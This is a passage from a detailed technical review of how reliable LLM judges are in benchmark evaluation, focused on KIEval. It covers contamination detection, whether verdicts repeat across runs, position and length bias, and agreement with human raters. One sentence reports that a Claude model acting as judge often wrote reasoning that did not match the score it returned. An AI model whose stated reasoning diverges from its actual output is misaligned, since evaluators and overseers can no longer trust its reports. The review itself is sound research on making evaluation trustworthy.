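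Their own method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem and then solve it again in a different way. It measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If the pattern of uncertainty is very similar in both solutions, the model may be stuck on a solution path that earned rewards in training.

Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. This is better than the older methods, but it still ranks a clean question as more suspicious than a leaked one in about a third of comparisons. Some of the tests were small, since each year's AIME competition has only 30 problems. Tao and colleagues found that Self-Critique worked better on questions with fewer signs of an earlier leak in pre-training, so a question that leaked at both stages may be harder to trace.

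Leaks in fine-tuning can also become harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests ten detectors. Several could detect a leak that included worked solutions, but they performed worse after the model went through reinforcement learning, even though much of the inflation in accuracy remained. When the leak came at the end of an advanced reasoning model's training, most detectors performed close to chance. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so confidence no longer distinguished leaked questions from unseen ones.

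For a reasoning model, a negative result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean. Comparing scores on old and new questions should be more robust because it doesn't rely on the model's probabilities. But if the leaked questions also made the model better at similar new ones, ConStat would count that improvement as real ability. Neither study tested ConStat or KIEval on its contaminated reasoning models.

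## Whether the judge repeats its verdicts and favours some answers

Every use of a KIEval score, including the search for contamination, depends on the judge's marks. If the judge would give the same reply a 3 today and a 2 tomorrow, a small gap between two candidates may mean nothing. Even a larger gap may be misleading if the judge gives higher marks to long answers or a familiar style.

### Judging the same answers again

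In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can compare more than two sets of verdicts. A value of 1 means identical verdicts, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

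| Judge | Does the summary agree with its source? | Which MT-Bench conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most stable of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. When the judges marked summaries from 1 to 5, the two Qwen-based models gave fairly stable marks for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unstable on fluency.

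In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used far more repeats on far fewer questions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so a judge that prefers answer A in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in some questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, while GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on another eight and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. The highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

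These rates are probably higher than usual because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers similar in quality. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some flips may come from the order rather than from chance. In this design, a judge that always picked the first answer would flip about half the time, even though its verdict would never change if the order stayed the same.

The two models also scored each answer separately out of 10, which is closer to what KIEval's judge does. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points. The average difference between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

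Random instability affects averages much less than verdicts on single answers. With the same amount of noise, and if the errors were independent, an MT-Bench average over 160 replies would have a margin of only about 0.09 points. KIEval's errors are probably not fully independent, though, because its judge rereads its own earlier evaluations, and one harsh mark may lead to others in the same interview.

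### How many repeats a stable verdict needs

The obvious remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. To find out how many repeats this takes, Yagubyan drew small random samples from the 50 verdicts on each question and checked how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched the overall majority 86.6% of the time.

| Questions | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
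|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with an average flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with an average flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The overall figure of 11 is therefore too many for about half the questions and too few for the other half. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 repeats to find the close cases and then judging those 20 to 50 times. If the verdict still doesn't settle, reporting a tie seems more accurate than reporting a winner.

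Marking every reply 11 times in KIEval would raise the judge's share of the cost from about $22 to $237 per candidate and dataset, at 2024 prices. But the judge can mark saved conversations again without a new interview, so marking the replies in just 20 of the 200 interviews 11 times would cost about $24 and show how unstable the marks are.

### Why a fixed seed and zero temperature are not enough

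KIEval sets the temperature to zero and uses a fixed seed to make its results reproducible. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. A seed determines the sequence of random choices, so the same seed should lead to the same output.

Suppose that at normal settings, a judge gives a reply a 3 in 55 of 100 runs and a 2 in the other 45. With a fixed seed, it gives the same mark every time, but another seed might have produced the other mark. At temperature zero, it also gives the same mark every time, which hides how close the decision was. That mark may not even be the more common one, because KIEval's judge writes a comment before each mark, and the most probable opening words could lead to a comment followed by a 2.

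Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". They had three small models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in the verdicts comes from one underlying judgment rather than random error. At temperature zero, omega was 1 because every run gave the same output. At 0.25, the next lowest temperature, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

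Reliability did not rise steadily as the temperature fell. For Llama 3 8B on one set of reasoning questions, omega was 0.71 at temperature 1 and 0.66 at 0.25. Omega's jump to 1 at temperature 0 therefore comes from removing the randomness, not from a clearer preference for one answer. The models are outdated, and omega is designed for numerical scores, so it may not suit a choice between five letters. But any judge that samples its output has the same basic problem.

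Setting the temperature to zero does not always make verdicts repeatable. In Yagubyan's experiment, it reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still had a flip rate of 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service. If he also shuffled the answers in this test, a preference for the first or second position could explain them too.

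Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off the randomness also makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy on the summaries fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual spread between runs. Taking the majority verdict from three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

Repeating the same prompt cannot show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, so at least some of the repeats should use different wording.

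### Repeating a whole interview

Repeating an interview can change the questions and answers as well as the marks. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* reports how much scores varied over five runs in which the candidates' answers were partly random. The table shows the standard deviation of the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at three of the five attempts:

| Questions | 1st attempt | 3rd attempt | 5th attempt |
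|---|---|---|---|
| DepthQA | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Easier MATH problems | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| Harder MATH problems | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.133 |

On hard problems, most candidates fail at first, so scores start similarly low in every run. Some then succeed after a hint and others don't, which makes the runs diverge. On DepthQA, nearly all scores end up close to the maximum, leaving little room for variation.

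The researchers conclude that the method is robust in most cases. But the later scores are least repeatable on hard problems, which are the most useful for comparing strong models. A published score after feedback should therefore include its spread over several runs. The same applies to KIEval, whose two published scores for Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model differ by 3.5 points.

### Prediction sets

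A judge can also report a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) built such ranges, called prediction sets, for 240 news summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. The sets should contain the average human score, rounded to a whole number, at least 90% of the time.

To build the sets, they took half of the summaries and measured the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores. They then found the distance *q* that covered at least 90% of these differences, with a small correction for sample size. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every score within *q* of the judge's score. If *q* is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5. If *q* is 2 and the judge gives a 3, the set covers the whole scale, so the judge's score is uninformative.

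The table shows the average number of scores in a set:

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

A relevance score narrowed the human score to about three of the five possible values, while a fluency score ruled out almost none. Except on coherence, the criterion mattered much more than the judge.

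These sets measure how close the judge's scores are to people's, not whether the judge repeats itself. A judge that always scored two points below people would have wide sets, even though its scores were stable and ranked the summaries correctly. Gupta and Kumar attribute the wide fluency sets to the fact that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left the judges little variation to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that gave every fluent summary a 5 would have narrow sets. The judges probably scored many summaries well below the human marks.

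Gupta and Kumar also suggest using a set's width to decide which summaries a human should check. But *q* is the same for every summary that a judge scores on a given criterion, so the width varies mainly because sets are cut off at the ends of the 1-to-5 scale. With a *q* of 2, a score of 3 gets a set of all five scores, while a score of 5 gets a set of three. Within single criteria, the correlation between width and the judge's actual error ranged from −0.01 to 0.34. The overall correlation of 0.58 seems to come mainly from differences between criteria.

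KIEval could use the same method for its overall mark, but it would need new human ratings to do so for accuracy or logic.

### Item response analysis

Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges. The hidden quality of a text replaces the student's ability, and each version of the judge's prompt replaces an exam question.

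If θ is the quality of a text, the probability that the judge gives it a mark of *k* or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

Here β*ₖ* is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a mark of at least *k* as a lower one, and α is how sharply the marks respond to differences in quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but the quality of a text is the same across versions, so the model can separate the effect of the prompt from real differences between texts.

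Choi and colleagues tested judges with the original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge had to pass two checks. The first measured how much the estimated quality varied among texts that received the same mark, and the standard deviation of this figure across the four prompts had to be less than 10% of its average. The second required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

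Seven judges scored news summaries on four criteria, and only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both checks. GPT-4o passed on every criterion except coherence, where the variation across prompts was 29%. For GPT-4o-mini, the variation was only 6% on coherence but 92% on factual consistency. A judge's results on one criterion are therefore a poor predictor of its results on another.

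Sensitivity to the prompt was the main problem. Seventeen combinations failed the first check, and only four failed the second. Those four were all on factual consistency, perhaps because most summaries were faithful and there were few real differences to find. The 10% limit is a convention, and a figure based on four prompts is imprecise, so 9% is not clearly better than 11%.

### Changing the judge

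Yu and colleagues had two judges score three candidates on ARC-Challenge:

| Candidate | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 |

GPT-4 scored the first and last candidates 21.1 points apart, while Claude scored them 7.7 points apart. If the pass mark were 90, only GPT-3.5 would pass with GPT-4 as judge, but all three candidates would pass with Claude as judge.

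The ranking stayed the same because a judge can be more lenient, or use less of the scale, without changing the order. Suppose a strict judge gives three candidates average marks of 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5, and a lenient one gives them 3.4, 3.8 and 3.9. The lenient judge's marks are higher and closer together, but both judges rank the candidates in the same order.

Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the two judges' scores. The published scores give the same figure when all 18 are pooled (five criteria and an overall score for each of the three candidates). The correlation therefore depends partly on patterns across the criteria, as well as on whether the judges agree about the candidates. For example, both judges gave the Llama models much higher scores for relevance than for conciseness.

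Rankings are also more likely to change with the judge when candidates' scores are close. GPT-4 scored Llama 2 70B above Llama 2 7B for conciseness, by 75.6 to 71.7, while Claude put the smaller model ahead, by 85.2 to 84.6. In the main KIEval results for ARC-Challenge, four of the seven candidates scored between 74.4 and 78.6, so another judge could easily put those four in a different order.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a newer or larger judge is not always better. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of 18 steps from one version to the next, only two brought a statistically significant improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. Developers who replace a judge should therefore score the same saved answers with the old and new versions and publish both results.

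### Several judges at once

Using several judges can balance out individual faults, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five are wrong on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that a model judging the same comparison repeatedly tends to make the same errors. For Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with a majority of five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

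Repeated judging can settle a verdict that varies by chance, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. A panel's report should therefore include the majority verdict, each judge's result, and how often the judges were wrong together.

### Long answers

Judges may prefer long answers even when the extra words add nothing. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* reports a correlation of 0.371 between answer length and score on DepthQA under ordinary judging, and this correlation weakened as the interview went on. The researchers take this as a sign that interviews can reduce length bias.

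However, longer answers may actually be better, so this correlation alone doesn't prove bias. The correlation may also have weakened in later rounds because most scores were close to the maximum, which left little variation for length to explain. The six candidates' average scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.987 at the first attempt. By the third, five of them averaged between 0.958 and 0.999, and the sixth averaged 0.907.

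Adding useless text to an answer is a better test, because any change in the verdict must come from the judge. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.55 on Yang and colleagues' measure of this effect and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13, so better judges were less affected, but still affected. Swapping the order of the two answers showed the same pattern, changing 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's.

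KIEval limits the effect of a judge's preference for longer answers with a word limit and a separate conciseness score. AlpacaEval has no such score, and a preference for length could explain part of Llama 2 70B's lead over GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval. One could check this by shortening Llama's answers without removing content and judging them again.

### A judge's own answers

A judge may also prefer its own answers or those of related models, perhaps because they match its style. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may simply be better.

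In Yagubyan's experiment, answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from the larger GPT-4o. When each model acted as judge, GPT-4o-mini chose answer A on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini chose it on 17. Yagubyan presents GPT-4o-mini's result as a bias towards the first position, but he also describes the order as random and acknowledges that self-preference may play a part. The two judges' results are too close, and the sample too small, to establish self-preference.

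In KIEval, GPT-4 may have favoured a related model when acting as a judge. It gave GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, a much larger lead over Llama 2 70B than Claude did. This could reflect a preference for OpenAI's style, but it could also reflect Claude's tendency to give almost every model high marks. The comparison didn't evaluate any Claude models, so it can't show whether Claude would favour its own family.

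A clearer test would have two judges from different companies score answers from both companies' models. If each judge scored its own company's answers higher than the other judge did, after adjusting for how lenient each judge is overall, self-preference would be the likely reason. Until someone has tested a judge this way, it is safer to use judges unrelated to the candidates.

### Stress tests

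Several of these checks can be automated. A common method, used in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), is to run the judge with and without a possible source of bias and count how often the verdict stays the same. This method needs a control in which nothing changes between the two runs. Otherwise, a judge that changes 14% of its verdicts by chance will look biased in every test.

*Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, presents an open-source tool that includes such a control. The tool submits identical copies of an answer to see whether the verdict changes by chance. It also alters an answer's spacing, wording or length while keeping the same content, which should not affect the verdict. Other alterations reverse the meaning or add a violation, and these should change the verdict. People can check the altered answers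 before the judge evaluates them.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude models as judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. The judges mostly did well on two safety benchmarks that require a yes-or-no verdict, but did worse at scoring student essays from 1 to 6. Gemini, for example, gave the expected score to only 40% of paraphrased essays. Changes in layout, such as extra spaces or blank lines, produced the lowest average results on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers tested them.

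The essay results look worse partly because only an exact match counted. The judges' average error was between 0.23 and 0.48 points, and their scores correlated with the expected ones at 0.90 or higher, so many of the misses must have been small. A one-point shift matters if 4 is the pass mark, but it may hardly affect a ranking based on many essays.

Most of the tests used only ten samples, so one changed verdict moved the result by 10 percentage points. With so few samples, Gemini's true rate on paraphrased essays could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The tool is therefore more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for choosing between judges with similar results, unless the user creates many more samples.

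In early trials on transcripts of AI agents at work, the researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often didn't match the score it returned, a fault that the standard tests don't cover. They therefore replaced Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 for that benchmark. Researchers could check saved KIEval interviews for the same fault by comparing the judge's comments with its marks.

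## Whether the judge can recognise a wrong answer

A judge can be perfectly consistent, ignore length and layout, and still give a false statement full marks for accuracy. To test whether its verdicts are valid, researchers need to compare them with human verdicts or an answer key.

### KIEval's check against people

Yu and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from all five datasets and seven candidates, and cut each to a single question and reply. Three raters independently marked every reply from 1 to 4, and the average of their marks became the human score. All three were among the paper's authors, although they had not seen the models' outputs before.

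Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of raters ranged from 0.580 to 0.650 and averaged 0.624. If chance agreement was around 30%, two raters gave the same mark about 74% of the time.

The table shows how closely several automatic methods matched the human scores:

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIEval, overall mark | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.721 |
| MT-Bench's judge | 0.520 | 0.494 | 0.405 |
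| BERTScore | 0.189 | 0.336 | 0.250 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.209 | 0.268 | 0.200 |
| METEOR | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The last three are older measures that compare a reply with a model answer, which GPT-4 wrote for this test.

The same version of GPT-4 gave both the KIEval and the MT-Bench marks, so KIEval's lead must come from its instructions. The lead is also too large to be luck. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.74 to 0.87 for KIEval and 0.36 to 0.65 for MT-Bench.

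But the comparison's design favours KIEval. The raters used KIEval's scale and scoring guide, and their instructions named four of its five criteria. MT-Bench's judge followed different instructions and scored out of 10. Part of the gap may therefore arise only because a judge agrees more closely with people who follow the same guide.

The sample also mixed candidates as far apart in ability as GPT-3.5 and MPT 7B. A judge that could only tell clear replies from confused ones would still get a fairly high correlation. It is harder to tell which of two otherwise good replies contains an error.

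### What the check leaves untested

The raters saw one round at a time, so this test doesn't show whether the judge detects an answer that contradicts one from an earlier round, or whether the judge ends interviews for good reasons.

The raters also helped create the method, so they probably had a shared idea of what deserves a 3. Outside raters might agree less with each other and with GPT-4.

The third gap is the raters' expertise. The questions ranged from school science to law and Chinese exams, and three researchers are unlikely to be experts in all of these. If GPT-4 and the raters both scored a fluent but false reply highly, the correlation would rise even though both were wrong.

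Some evidence suggests that LLM judges do worse on expert material. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Another language model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee. The models are now old, but the result shows why a judge that agrees with human graders on general questions can't be assumed to be reliable in a specialist field.

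### The assumption that the judge knows more

Yu and colleagues assume that a capable model can reliably evaluate less capable ones. The question filter is meant to support this assumption by dropping the seed questions that the judge model gets wrong.

The filter is least effective on the hardest questions. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 85% right, and about 6% of the questions that pass the filter are lucky guesses. If it knows only 20% of the answers, it gets 40% right, and half of the questions that pass are lucky guesses.

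The filter also covers only the seed questions, and nothing in KIEval checks whether the judge can answer the follow-up questions. For example, GPT-4 may know why a metal spoon in a drawer feels colder than a wooden one but be wrong about which feels hotter after an hour in an oven. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not be enough as the only judge for mathematics, coding and fact-checking, or for candidates more advanced than itself.

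### Candidates as strong as the judge

In 2024 GPT-4 was clearly stronger than all seven candidates. For the strongest models of 2026, there may be no clearly stronger judge.

The filter then removes the questions that the candidate could answer and the judge could not, so the results don't show what the candidate does best. In the follow-ups, the judge may give a low mark to a correct reply that goes beyond its own knowledge. A high score would mean that the candidate agrees with the judge, which doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

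A weaker judge can still be useful, since recognising the better of two answers is often easier than producing it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the strongest models of an earlier half-year to judge newer ones. For 16 newer models, judging answers in pairs gave better predictions than scoring them one at a time. The median gap in squared error between the two methods was 0.78, while switching among the three strongest older judges typically changed the error by 0.30.

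KIEval scores replies one at a time. Comparing replies in pairs might work better for strong candidates, but each candidate gets different follow-up questions, which makes their replies hard to compare side by side.

Another option is to help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model proposes an answer to a code or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge reads the whole exchange. In every pairing, the debating model solved more of the problems than the judge did. KIEval's questioner could not easily also serve as the critic, because it is instructed to stay neutral.

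### How errors build up in an interview

An error in an ordinary test affects one question, but one in an interview can affect every later round, as in this invented continuation of the spoon interview.

The questioner asks why the wooden spoon stays cooler than the metal one during an hour in an oven at 50 °C. In fact both spoons reach 50 °C, as the candidate correctly replies. The judge shares the questioner's misconception and gives the reply a 1 for accuracy. The questioner then asks how the candidate's answer fits with wood being a poor conductor. If the candidate gives way, it says something false. If it repeats its correct answer, the judge may lower its marks again or even stop the interview for repetition.

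Suppose this happens in the second of five rounds, and the candidate would otherwise have scored 4 for accuracy in every round. If the judge mistakenly gives a 1 in that round only, KIEval's weighted average falls from 4 to 3.30. If the same misunderstanding leads the judge to give a 1 in every later round too, the average falls to 1.86.

In KIEval, a wrong mark can affect later marks because the judge rereads its earlier evaluations. The questioner never sees those evaluations, so a wrong mark doesn't affect the next question.

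In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* the link is more direct, because the verdict decides whether the candidate gets a hint or moves on. The researchers put GPT-4o's accuracy as an interviewer at about 90%, which matches the average of their checks on its rewritten questions (89.5%), feedback (85.8%) and follow-up questions (93.8%).

None of these figures measures how often GPT-4o correctly judged a reply right or wrong. The researchers checked, for example, whether its feedback fitted the candidate's reply, agreed with the reference solution and avoided giving away the answer. On MATH, GPT-4o also had the correct answer in its prompt, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how well GPT-4o would recognise a wrong answer without that help.

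The researchers also counted how often the interviewer's feedback was correct in every turn so far. If errors were independent, a 90% accurate interviewer would make at least one mistake in 19 of 100 interviews by the second turn and in 27 by the third. The measured rate fell by only 1.6 points by the second turn and 4 by the third. From a 90% start, that would mean about 14 flawed interviews by the third turn instead of 27.

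GPT-4o's errors cluster, so an interview that starts with bad feedback is likely to get more of it. Either the first error causes the later ones, as the researchers suggest, or some problems are harder for GPT-4o to judge.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest recent test of judges, reported in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they had 21 models from nine providers judge pairs of answers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts.

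On MT-Bench, a judge's verdict is right if it matches the preference of human experts, who made 2,391 comparisons. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

The table shows seven of the judges. The last column is the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

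| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement | JudgeBench, agreement | JudgeBench, kappa | Changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.606 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% | 0.487 | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.309 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.283 | 25.3% |
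| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.289 | 36.7% |

A judge can match people's preferences well and still often fail to recognise a wrong answer. These judges look almost equally good on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half the pairs right, the best make few mistakes while the weakest are wrong about a third of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

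This matters for the interview frameworks because *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* uses GPT-4o as its judge and JudgeAgent uses GPT-4.1. Both give the judge a reference answer for many questions, which should help. KIEval's judge, an older version of GPT-4, was not among the 21. It also has to mark each reply on its own, without a second answer that might reveal an error by disagreeing.

The results for the best judges are encouraging, but they come from pairs with known answers, and a judge may do worse on follow-up questions that no one has checked. But Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair, and some judges would probably do better without these restrictions.

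### Agreement, chance and ties

Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement rates make judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people in 84.9% of cases, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. The gap between the two measures was at least 33.8 points for every judge.

Chance can't explain the whole gap between agreement and kappa, because 84.9% agreement with a chance level of one third would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and ties are hard for a judge to match.

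A kappa of 0.511 is also not low for MT-Bench, where human experts had a kappa of about 0.45 with one another on the first turn when ties counted. MT-Bench may be unable to separate the best judges because people disagree so often about which answer is better.

Kappa can also mislead on RewardBench, because the standard set-up always puts the preferred answer first. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time is right 90% of the time, but the expected chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues predicted kappas close to zero for this reason. After they randomised the order of the answers, the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

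### Stable but biased judges

Qwen3 8B was the most stable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself over repeated runs. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one position in about 69% of its verdicts, compared with the 50% expected without bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a stability of 0.988 and a weaker bias, favouring one position in 62.5% of its verdicts.

Length mattered much less. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These correlations come from one prompt on one benchmark and don't adjust for quality.

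Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before anyone uses a judge:

- Report kappa or a similar measure next to plain agreement.
- Swap the order of the answers.
- Repeat every verdict at least three times without reusing saved responses.
- Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
- If stability is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10.

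Most of this applies to KIEval, but its judge sees only one reply, so there is no order to swap. The second benchmark is especially useful because KIEval's own check, like MT-Bench, measures agreement with people's opinions.

### Judging with a reference answer

KIEval's published judge prompt contains no reference answer. GPT-4's results on Zheng and colleagues' mathematics questions suggest that adding one is the simplest way to help a judge recognise errors.

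A model can write the reference answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast judges that give a verdict without writing their reasoning. With one model-written reference per question, the best judge came close to a reasoning judge on correctness at about a sixteenth of the cost. On long inputs, the fast judges still trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points, which would matter for a judge reading a five-round interview.

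In KIEval, the questioner could write a reference answer with each question, before seeing the reply. Writing these answers for 1,000 rounds would cost about $8 more at 2024 prices. They would help only where the questioner knows the answer.

However, a judge does not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing true reference answers with false ones. If the true answer to a question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might name someone who never played football. Each judge was told to mark an answer as correct only if it matched the reference, and was given one answer that matched and one that didn't.

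The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the false references drawn at random from other questions:

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

With true references, nearly every result across the four datasets was above 90%. With false references, many judges relied on their prior knowledge instead, most often by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor examples solved the problem.

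A judge that rejects a false reference has the facts right, so the rejection is not always bad. Evaluators have more reason to worry when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, but Lee and colleagues' results are more reassuring on this case. For questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, they compared the true reference with one that repeated the judge's mistake, and accuracy was nearly the same with both. This suggests that judges usually accept a correction when they lack the correct answer, and resist mainly when they have high confidence in their own.

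### References that are incomplete or misread

A correct reference answer can still leave out other valid answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that, during development, many models kept giving the same "wrong" answer to some questions, which was actually a correct synonym missing from the answer list. Looking for errors that many models share is an easy way to find such gaps.

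Some questions have more than one meaning. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a check of 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave with a reference answer available. The question was about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. The reference answer was the name of an actor from the film, while the candidate answer was that the characters have no names. Gemini ignored the reference and accepted the candidate answer, which is arguably the better verdict.

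Judges can also miss that an answer contradicts the reference. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember facts about a user, classifies 96 errors made by DeepSeek-R1 as judge. In 21 of them, the judge accepted a wrong answer as correct, and in another 30 it called a wrong answer merely incomplete. Its main weakness was therefore being too generous to wrong answers, which accounted for 51 of the 96 errors. Because the sample contains only errors, it doesn't show how often the judge made them.

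Extra material in the prompt can make a judge perform worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on 120 records of AI agents at work, with and without the policy the agents were supposed to follow. Adding the policy made the judge too strict and lowered its score on one of the study's main measures from 0.736 to 0.580. Evaluators should therefore test a judge with exactly the material it will have in use.

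### Checkers for mathematics and code

For some questions, a program can replace the judge. If the answer to the rewritten cake problem should be 5*y*, the program can substitute several numbers for *y* and check whether the candidate's formula gives the same results. It can also run the candidate's code on test cases, as in Rontogiannis and colleagues' programming interview.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses judge models only for criteria that a program can't compute. One of its judges changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. In another test, judging cost more than twice as much as the work being judged.

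Checkers are less useful for explanations. A program can confirm the final number in a solution but usually not the argument behind it, unless the candidate writes a formal proof. For proofs in ordinary language, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared models' scores with human scores. The rank correlation was 0.715 for Claude Opus, 0.704 for Gemini and between 0.62 and 0.68 for cheaper judges. The cheaper judges were about as good as the other two at deciding whether a proof should pass, but worse at grading its quality.

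KIEval could have a program check any calculation in a reply and leave the rest to the judge. Yu and colleagues suggest this kind of combination for future work.

### Correcting the judge with an expert sample

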